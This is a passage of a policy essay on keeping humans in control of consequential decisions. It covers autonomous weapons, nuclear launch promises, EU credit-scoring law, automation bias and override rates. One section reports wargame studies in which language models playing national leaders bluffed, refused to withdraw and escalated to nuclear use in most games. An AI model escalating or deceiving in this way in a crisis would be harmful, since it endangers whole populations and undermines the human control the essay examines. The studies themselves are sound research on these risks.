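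Some evidence supports the second explanation. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) criticises a January Pentagon memo that prioritises rapid AI adoption in pursuit of "Military AI Dominance". According to the organisation, the memo "apparently" removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. Yet IANS still described that requirement as Pentagon policy in September, so the memo's effect on weapons already under review is uncertain.

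The Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself, but only Congress can change a statute. The Senate took up autonomous weapons in its defence bill for 2027. Congress was still weighing additions to the annual defence bill on 3 December 2026, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

### A supplier that set its own limit

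Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to keep lethal decisions with humans through its terms of business. It asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He soon signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use" of its products.

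Anthropic's condition covered only fully autonomous weapons, so it did not rule out using AI to list targets that people then approve, however quickly they review the list. The Washington Post reported that the US military used one of the company's chatbots to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. OpenAI's clause limits autonomy even less, because it forbids only what the law already forbids, and existing law does not require a person to approve each strike.

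Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company requested a rehearing. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

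The Pentagon has a fair argument that politicians, whom voters can remove, should decide how the country fights, rather than the directors of a software company. But the government could have acted on that principle by declining Anthropic's terms and buying from another company, without labelling Anthropic a risk.

A company that can still influence its model after a sale can enforce a limit on how the buyer uses it, but the court's majority accepted this ability as a security risk. A company without this ability would have to discover a breach, possibly in a classified operation, and then sue. The Pentagon also had another supplier ready, so such a limit would hold only if every company with a good enough model insisted on it.

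## Nuclear launch

Governments that resist a fixed rule on autonomous weapons have been more willing to promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, find very little interest anywhere in full automation, although a guaranteed machine response could in principle strengthen deterrence. But a leader's order comes near the end of a series of steps, and the promises differ in how many of those steps they cover.

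### From warning to order

Suppose Russia fires missiles from its silos at the United States. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, put the usual time from launch to impact at under 30 minutes. The exact procedures for a president to respond before the warheads land are secret, but published accounts, notably by Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, allow a rough timetable. In the last column, narrow promises cover only "the decision" to use nuclear weapons, and wide ones also cover "informing and executing" it.

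| Minutes after launch | Step | What AI does or could do | Which promises cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites register the heat of the rocket engines | Tell rocket exhaust from fires and reflections | Wide |
| 1–5 | Warning crews report how confident they are; ground radar may confirm only later | Combine sensor data and estimate confidence | Wide |
| 5–10 | Officers reach the president and describe the attack and the possible responses | Summarise intelligence, draw up or rank responses | Wide |
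| 10–20 | The president decides | Predict what the enemy will do next | Narrow and wide |
| 20–25 | Officers check and send the order, and crews launch | Route and verify messages | Wide |

Missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half the time or less, leaving the president a few minutes or none.

US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, already uses AI. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes its head, who told Congress in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped analyse large streams of data. It is unclear from this statement whether AI helps with missile warning. Kimball also worries that software could devise the options presented in a briefing to a president who has only minutes to decide. The president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement,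 even if those options are bad.

A president may receive more than one menu of options. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which guard their independence and will probably use their own AI systems. Conflicting assessments could confuse the president, but they would at least reveal uncertainty that a single merged recommendation might hide.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt the main argument for AI in early warning, which is that a faster assessment leaves people more time to think. A system's average accuracy does not show whether a particular alarm is right, AI can make errors that no human observer would make, and its workings are often opaque. Officers would therefore have to check the alarm, which could use up the time the AI had saved.

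A warning system that never misses a real attack and wrongly reports one on only one day in 10,000 would raise a false alarm about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack in any given year is one in 1,000, the system would still produce about 36 false alarms for every true one. A real attack is more likely during a crisis, so an alarm is more likely to be true then. Even so, a second sensor that fails for different reasons would help more than a faster reading of the first.

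### What governments have promised

Most of the wording in the table comes from Kimball's remarks and from Erskine and Miller.

| Date | Source | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | American, British and French paper for the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political promise |
| September 2024 | Blueprint from a summit in Seoul, with the support of 61 states | The same actions | Political promise |
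| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political promise |
| December 2024 | Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Recommendation |
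| 2026 | Russia's national report for the NPT review | Unspecified: people play "a decisive role" | Russia's own policy |
| 2026 | US national report for the NPT review | "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | US policy |

The 2022 wording is the broadest of the great powers' promises because it covers what is critical to informing a decision, which surely includes a report that missiles are on their way. It doesn't rule out using AI to produce that report, because it calls for human "control and involvement", which a crew could satisfy by reviewing a computer's assessment. The United States put the same sentence in the first draft of its 2023 declaration on military AI, but as Kimball notes, the published version omits it.

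The statement Biden and Xi agreed on is narrower. It covers the president's choice in the fourth row of the timetable and leaves each government free to automate everything before it. Section 1638 concerns what happens after the president gives an order, when people must act to carry it out. It is the only one of these commitments in a statute, but it sets no procedure or penalty. None of the others legally binds a nuclear-armed state.

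The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) uses stronger language. It "demands" human control and oversight of the entire command system and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The Assembly cannot enforce this demand. According to the United Nations, the vote on 1 December 2025 was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine opponents, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that no nuclear weapons state voted in favour.

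France and Britain thus opposed a resolution that cites their own promise with approval. They may have objected less to human control than to supervision by other countries. The United States gave a similar reason for opposing a companion resolution on military AI, saying it could lead to "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

Drafters at the spring 2026 NPT review conference removed the commitment to human control from the outcome document. Hassan Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* reports that an earlier version called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons, while a later one mentioned only discussions of emerging technologies. Rauf's *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) says that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. The clause would have failed anyway, because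 the conference ended on 22 May without adopting any document. Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the collapse largely to a US-Iranian dispute over a sentence about Iran.

In its national report for the same conference, Russia calls human involvement an "immutable constant" of its nuclear policy and promises strict oversight by the country's top leaders. The report does not specify which steps people control. Russia seems to be committing to keep people in control while refusing to accept an international text that specifies how.

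On 4 December 2026 the parties to a different treaty, which bans nuclear weapons outright, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### Launching and targeting

The US Congress could make part of the promise enforceable. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a version of the 2027 defence bill that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. But Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a bill on 2 June.

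Suppose officers offer a president three responses to an attack, each with targets chosen by software. When she picks one, she has decided to launch, which satisfies the Senate's clause. But the software has decided whether to target missile silos on an empty plain or a command bunker beneath a city, and that choice could determine how many people die and whether the enemy attacks cities in return.

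Gillibrand's ban would cover the choice of targets. Kimball wants a similar limit, both for peacetime war plans and for new targets chosen during a war. He would also keep the algorithms used for attack warning physically disconnected from launch authority. A ban on AI targeting would need to define the term carefully, because American planners have used computers to match warheads to targets for decades, and few people would want them to stop. Such a ban alone would not cover software used to warn the president that an attack is under way.

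NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the Senate had not yet debated the bill, which was still before Congress in early December.

### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Although the computer rated the alarm as highly reliable, Petrov reported a malfunction. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and radar had not confirmed the launches. He later put his confidence at about 50–50. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm.

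Petrov had no authority to launch nuclear weapons. His job was to inform the people who did, so a rule that reserves only the launch decision for humans would have let the Soviet Union replace him with software. The Biden–Xi statement, section 1638 and the Senate clause all have this gap. The 2022 promise also covers actions critical to informing the decision, which would include a report like Petrov's.

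It is less certain that Petrov's post will always need a human. His superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack, and another officer might have passed the alarm on. A current AI model could also flag five missiles as oddly few for a first strike. Someone like Petrov adds little if he sees only the machine's confidence rating. The case for keeping him is strongest if he judges by different evidence, because he is then less likely to make the same mistake as the machine.

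### Automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union did automate part of its response. In 1985 it put into service a system called Perimeter, designed to retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes roughly how it worked:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for light, radiation and shocks from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
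3. The system checked whether its links to the military leadership still worked.
4. If it found explosions and dead links, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. Those officers could launch special rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter without the officers, according to Hoffman, but the leadership rejected it. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

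Perimeter fits the narrow promise of human control over "the decision", since people switch it on and other people launch the rockets. But a machine determines when the bunker officers receive their authority, and it may be their only source of information about the outside world. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system, defended it as a way to give leaders more time, because a leader who knows that retaliation is assured can wait to find out whether an alarm is false. His argument is serious because it uses automation late in the chain to relieve pressure on the human decision earlier.

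In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that stealthier and faster missiles were shortening the time between warning and impact so much that a president might be unable to respond. They proposed considering an AI system with responses chosen in advance that would detect an attack, decide what to do and direct American forces. Unlike Perimeter, it would not need officers in a bunker to make the final decision.

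Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. He strongly favoured military AI, except in nuclear command and control. Engineers have no records of real nuclear attacks on which to train or test such a system, so they would have to rely on simulations. A false alarm like Petrov's could start a war before anyone noticed the error.

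An automatic nuclear response would differ from Australia's automated disability claims, although Lowther and McGiffin could reply that the president, like the head of the disability scheme, would still decide, only earlier. The scheme sends cases outside its rules to a person, while an automatic nuclear response is meant for situations with no time to do that. The lack of time is also a weaker reason for automation than it seems, because American submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, and a president who waited for the first explosion could still retaliate. Protecting the president's communications would address the problem better, since a surviving submarine is of little use if nobody can send it an order.

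### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models would behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, and chose what to announce and what to do, so it could bluff. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes made an action more violent than the model intended.

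In 95% of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Full strategic attacks were rare. No model surrendered or withdrew, though they sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline, a bad trait for launch decisions, which may have to be made within ten minutes.

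The results are weaker evidence of what a current model would do in a real crisis. Payne ran few games, newer models have replaced the three he tested, and a model may treat a fictional war as a contest to win. He also didn't have humans play the same game, so it is hard to know how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the scenario.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, let language models run eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on many choices but differed significantly on others.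 Telling the models that the simulated players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices, so the models were poor stand-ins for particular people.

All three experiments put models in the role governments have promised to keep for humans. A model is much more likely to be used to brief a leader than to replace one. To test how such briefings affect decisions, researchers would need to show human players a model's forecast and recommendation under a deadline, then compare their choices with those of players who saw neither.

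## When a recommendation becomes the decision

A president who chooses from options drawn up by software still officially makes the decision, as does a judge who signs a chatbot's draft. It is harder to tell whether either of them really decided. The leading court ruling on that question concerns a woman's loan application in Germany.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

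Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. If the lender's refusal was the only decision, SCHUFA had made none and the article did not apply to it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, rejected that view. The judges considered three conditions:

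1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must be solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was.
3. It must seriously affect the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases".

If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22, even if a banker later signs the refusal. The judges worried that any other reading would make the article easy to get around. SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

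The judgment does not ban scoring. Article 22 allows automated decisions when the person explicitly consents, when a contract makes them necessary, or when a law with suitable safeguards authorises them. The GDPR also does not cover criminal policing or national defence, so the ruling does not directly apply in several of the areas where people most want a human to decide.

The judges did not define "strongly" either. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depended on a finding of fact about how banks use the score. If a lender treated the same score as one factor among many, the score might not count as the decision.

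### Proving that the score decided

German courts have since disagreed about who must prove whether a score determined a lender's decision. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a court in Bayreuth presumed that the score determines lenders' decisions, since they pay for it, and required SCHUFA to prove otherwise. SCHUFA failed to do so, and the court awarded the claimant €3,000 for several breaches. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich require the claimant to show that the score determined a particular refusal. The Munich court repeated this requirement in July 2025 (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025). The higher courts' approach is fairer to an agency whose customers do weigh other evidence, but a rejected applicant seldom knows how the bank decided.

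Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also requires proof of a particular decision. A man had asked a credit agency to explain his score, which a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court found that a bad score could lead the company's system to refuse payment by instalments, and considered that enough. On 11 June 2026 the highest court annulled that ruling because the lower court had not established that the company made any decision about him.

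The same court had already applied the SCHUFA reasoning to public officials. Austria's employment service had built a system, AMAS, that estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work from facts such as age, gender, education and health, and sorted people into three groups. Those in the lowest group could get most kinds of support but not expensive specialised training. Advisers had the final say over the grouping, and the service argued that this made the decision human. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) replied that the bank in the SCHUFA case had the final say too. Training advisers to question the score might show that they did not rely on it alone, but the score could still determine the outcome. The court sent the case back for findings on how advisers used the score.

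In September 2025 the lower court found that the advisers' role was real. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* lists the court's reasons: advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first, they could correct the score, the software could not reverse their corrections, and managers could see if someone accepted every result. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a machine's recommendations without using their discretion, but the judges saw no sign of this here. Most of the court's reasons concern what advisers were told and allowed to do. Evidence of how often they corrected a score, and whether they corrected the right ones, would have been more convincing. The ruling came too late to matter to the service, which had already had to delete its data and abandon the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court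 Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

Legislators may still change these rules. A German draft law would give credit scoring its own legal basis, though Bitkom (2026), an industry association, complained that the February version still left companies uncertain. The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. The package cannot become law without the European Parliament's agreement.

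### Trust and first impressions

Several things can lead an official to follow advice that she is free to reject. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Bode (2025) notes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that this bias worsens under pressure and stress, which makes it a particular problem in war.

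Recommendations can strongly influence even specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, and they were free to disagree with it. When the suggested category was right, the radiologists chose correctly about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

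A related effect, anchoring, does not require trust in the machine. A number or draft that someone sees first pulls her answer towards it, even if she knows it is worthless. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of nine gave sentences of about eight months on average, and those who rolled three gave about five.

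A full draft probably anchors more than a number does, because it also settles which facts come first and which arguments need an answer. A judge who thinks a draft is too harsh may shorten the sentence by a month without asking whether she would have chosen prison at all. The timing of the advice also matters. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge imaginary defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it before forming their own view than after.

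### Seventy-two seconds

Even an unbiased official needs time to disagree with a recommendation. If she must review 300 recommendations in a six-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. A two-page file of 600 words takes about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so she can't read every file, and she also needs time to think about each case and record her answer.

She could instead spend 30 seconds on each of 270 cases and have seven and a half minutes for each of the other 30. This is sensible if she can tell which 30 deserve the attention. If she relies on the machine's confidence rating to choose them, she will miss the cases where the rating is high but the recommendation is wrong.

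Some reviewers have had far less than 72 seconds. In many American states, only a doctor may refuse a health insurance claim on medical grounds. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that the insurer Cigna met this requirement using a program called PxDx, which compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two did not match, the program passed the claim to a company doctor, who could sign refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

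Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software without AI, that it sped up payment for routine tests, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. The last point is fair, although patients could still be left with the bill. Whether the software was AI makes little difference to who decided. If a doctor takes about a second to sign, the list of approved diagnoses has already determined the outcome, and the people who wrote the list made the medical judgement.

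The most disputed case comes from Gaza. For *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct, and the army then approved wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

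The Israeli army denied this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the legal definition. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers with a long list and 20 seconds for each target may not have followed an order to examine each one independently. All six sources were anonymous, and no outsider has been able to inspect the system or the records of approval.

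### The cost of disagreeing

Accepting a recommendation often takes less work than rejecting it. An official may only have to click a button to accept, but have to write down the reasons for a rejection. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) tested a version of this with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong put in less effort and accepted more of the wrong suggestions than those who didn't.

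Chinese courts seem to have built their software so that rejecting a recommendation takes a judge extra work. Stephen Chen's 2022 *South China Morning Post* article, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, drew on an article by a senior official at the Supreme People's Court. It reported that judges had to consult the AI on every case and give a written explanation for the record if they rejected its recommendation. The court's December 2022 opinion lets judges decline AI help, but a judge who departs from a suggestion may still have to explain why.

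There is a good argument for asking judges to explain odd results, because a judge who has taken a bribe would find it harder to do so. But nobody asks an overworked judge why he adopted a bad recommendation.

The risk of blame also encourages people to follow recommendations. As Albright suggested of Kentucky's bail judges, official advice protects those who follow it, but not those who override it and turn out to be wrong.

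From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 questions, and the profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, considered furthest from work, were eligible for very little. Advisers could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group that studied the scheme. The group attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

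The Polish labour ministry had designed the tool to help advisers, and the low figure suggests that few of them treated it that way. But the figure may miss some disagreement, because an adviser who asked the questions could record an ambiguous answer in whichever way produced the profile she thought right, and the statistics would show no override. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme because parliament had not set out in statute which data the scheme could use. The government scrapped it the following year.

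Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. An officer answers a set of yes-or-no questions, and the software assigns a risk level that guides how much protection the woman receives. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the Eticas Foundation, reported that officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases. They could raise the level but not lower it, so disagreeing with the software would almost always have required the police to provide more protection.

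*An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, New York Times, 2024) describes how the police accepted the VioGén algorithm's low risk rating for Lobna Hemid, whose husband had beaten her. He killed her seven weeks later. A judicial review examined 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed and found that 55 of the women had been rated at low or negligible risk.

That number is alarming, but it does not show that officers would have done better without the system. The review covered only women who had died. The system gave lower ratings to a very large number of women, most of whom survived, so some killings would occur in those groups even if the tool were accurate. Spain's interior ministry defends VioGén as a way to direct limited police protection to the women most at risk. Judging the officers' part would require knowing how often they doubted a low rating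 but left it in place.

### What the reviewer never sees

A machine can also settle outcomes by choosing which cases a human reviews. Suppose a benefits agency's software flags 200 of 10,000 claims as possible fraud, and an investigator clears half of them. With a 50% override rate, she appears to be in control. But she had no say over which 200 people had to answer her questions, or over the other 9,800 claims, which may include frauds the software missed. Similarly, Cigna's doctors saw only the claims that PxDx had picked out for refusal.

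Which options the software lists matters just as much, as it does when a president picks from a menu of nuclear responses. If the list leaves out the best plan, an official would have to think of it herself, and the software appealed to her mainly because it spared her that work.

People who rely on a machine's recommendations may gradually lose the ability to judge without them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The researchers did not assign the doctors to AI at random, and a heavier workload might account for part of the fall. If the effect is real, a rule that keeps a trained human in charge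 becomes less effective over time, because the human gets less of the practice that good judgement depends on.

No comparable study has followed judges or officials for long enough to show the same loss. Judges and officials may be more at risk than doctors, who find out fairly often that they missed something. A caseworker who wrongly refuses an applicant a training course may never hear what happened to that person.

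### Experiments on deference

Experimental results are less uniform than the best-known cases. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after receiving a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about a teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first group did not follow the prediction more often than the second in any of the experiments, the last of which involved 1,345 civil servants. The study therefore found no sign that people defer to machines in particular.

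In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether an algorithm or an expert had supplied it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. It did not appear among the civil servants in the third experiment, perhaps because that experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits.

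Selective adherence is in some ways more worrying than blind obedience, because a reviewer who follows the machine only when it confirms her prejudices will override it often enough to look independent. Anna Greipl's *Deciding with AI Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) describes how this could happen in war. Software built to detect threatening movements might flag a civilian whose disability makes him walk unusually. An officer who also finds his movements suspicious will not notice the mistake. Greipl doubts that giving her more time would be enough to prevent this.

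The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test, published in 2025 as *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were about as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Their own preferences still affected the results, so they were not simply obeying the system, but their involvement did not remove the discrimination.

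*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that come closer to military decisions. The researchers showed people a quick series of images and asked them whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds in roughly two-thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell sharply. The participants were students and members of the public, who knew that nobody would die.

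In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew more were closer to the right balance. A short introductory course could therefore leave an army's officers more deferential to AI than if they had no training.

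Deference seems to depend heavily on whether people have information of their own to weigh against the advice, which would help explain why these studies differ. The Dutch participants had other evidence that pointed the other way and unlimited time to consider it. Holbrook's participants had only a few blurred images, which they could no longer see when the robot spoke. The bail judges in Dane County also fit this pattern, since they knew the case file and changed few decisions when they saw a risk score.

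### What an override rate can show

Polish advisers changed 0.58% of profiles, and Spanish officers changed about 5% of risk levels. Such figures alone prove little about whether anyone was really deciding, because the advice may have been right, although critics often cite them as proof that nobody was.

How often people override a tool doesn't show how well they review its recommendations. Suppose a tool makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases. An adviser who studies every file and catches every mistake will override it 1% of the time, but so will one who overrides it in ten cases chosen at random and probably catches none of the mistakes. High rates can mislead as well, since most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions than the tool they overrode.

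The override rate is more informative when the tool's error rate is known. If a tool makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and reviewers override it in 50, at least 50 mistakes get through. This is why the 90% accuracy figure in the account of Lavender is so damaging. If the officers are telling the truth, the army had reason to think that about one name in ten was wrong, and a check that mostly confirmed the target's sex could not have caught many of those errors. Nobody has a similar figure for the Polish profiles, and it is not clear what a correct profile would have been.

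The SCHUFA test has the same weakness. A bank that studied each application and nearly always agreed with an accurate score could look like a bank that never opened the files. This hardly matters to the woman who wanted the loan, since she needs to know how SCHUFA reached the score in either case. It matters more where a rule reserves the decision for a human, because someone who has thought a case through and agrees with the machine has done what the rule requires.

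Lewis and Sweeney (2025), in *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, propose a test that would count careful agreement with a recommendation as a decision, but not a reflexive click. They argue that the laws of war already assume a "conscientious and intentional operation of mind" by the people who carry out a state's obligations. This resembles the mental process that the majority in *Pintarich* looked for. The test's drawback is that nobody can observe that process directly. An inspector could learn most by checking what the reviewer did in cases where the machine was wrong, but she would need a way to know the right answer without relying on the machine.

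## Rules that try to keep the human decision real

Most rules that require a person to review a machine's output assume that the person can do it well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, which is to notice bad advice and correct it.

His other criticism is that a reviewer who catches few errors mainly makes a faulty system look safe. An agency can then adopt a tool it would otherwise have had trouble defending, and when the tool harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who approved the result. This criticism has become more pressing since he wrote. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in current American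 policy on government AI.

Green wants institutions to do most of the overseeing. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that any human review it proposes works. The public would then examine the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from critics, who now have to show that a reviewer is a formality.

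Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, replied in 2023 that institutions can plan for fallible overseers, much as democracies plan for fallible officials. The evidence is also less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests, since the Dutch civil servants and the bail judge in Dane County did not simply defer. Approval before launch can also become outdated, because caseloads and software change afterwards. Where a law reserves a decision for humans, an agency that finds its reviewers failing cannot remove them and must instead redesign their work or stop using the machine. So Green's demand for evidence is the most useful part of his proposal, and it applies to each of the designs below.

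### Warning people about automation bias

The EU AI Act relies on a weaker measure than any of those designs. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to override its output and to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. They doubt that the duty will achieve much, because the maker controls the screen and the instructions but the employer controls the workload and most of the training. A maker might also try to meet the duty by just adding a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier would read the article as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias, because it says oversight must be effective.

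Warning people about automation bias has some effect. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and colleagues taught people about the bias before a simulated flight task. The training made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the computer, but no better at noticing problems the computer failed to report.

### Holding back the machine's answer

A rule can bar AI from proposing an outcome, as Quebec's guidelines for judges do. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, gave people simulated AI help with choices about nutrition. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation chose better than people without help, as did people who saw only the explanation, but only the explanation-only group learned anything. This is encouraging for such rules, but choosing a meal is very different from sentencing someone, so the result may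 not hold in court.

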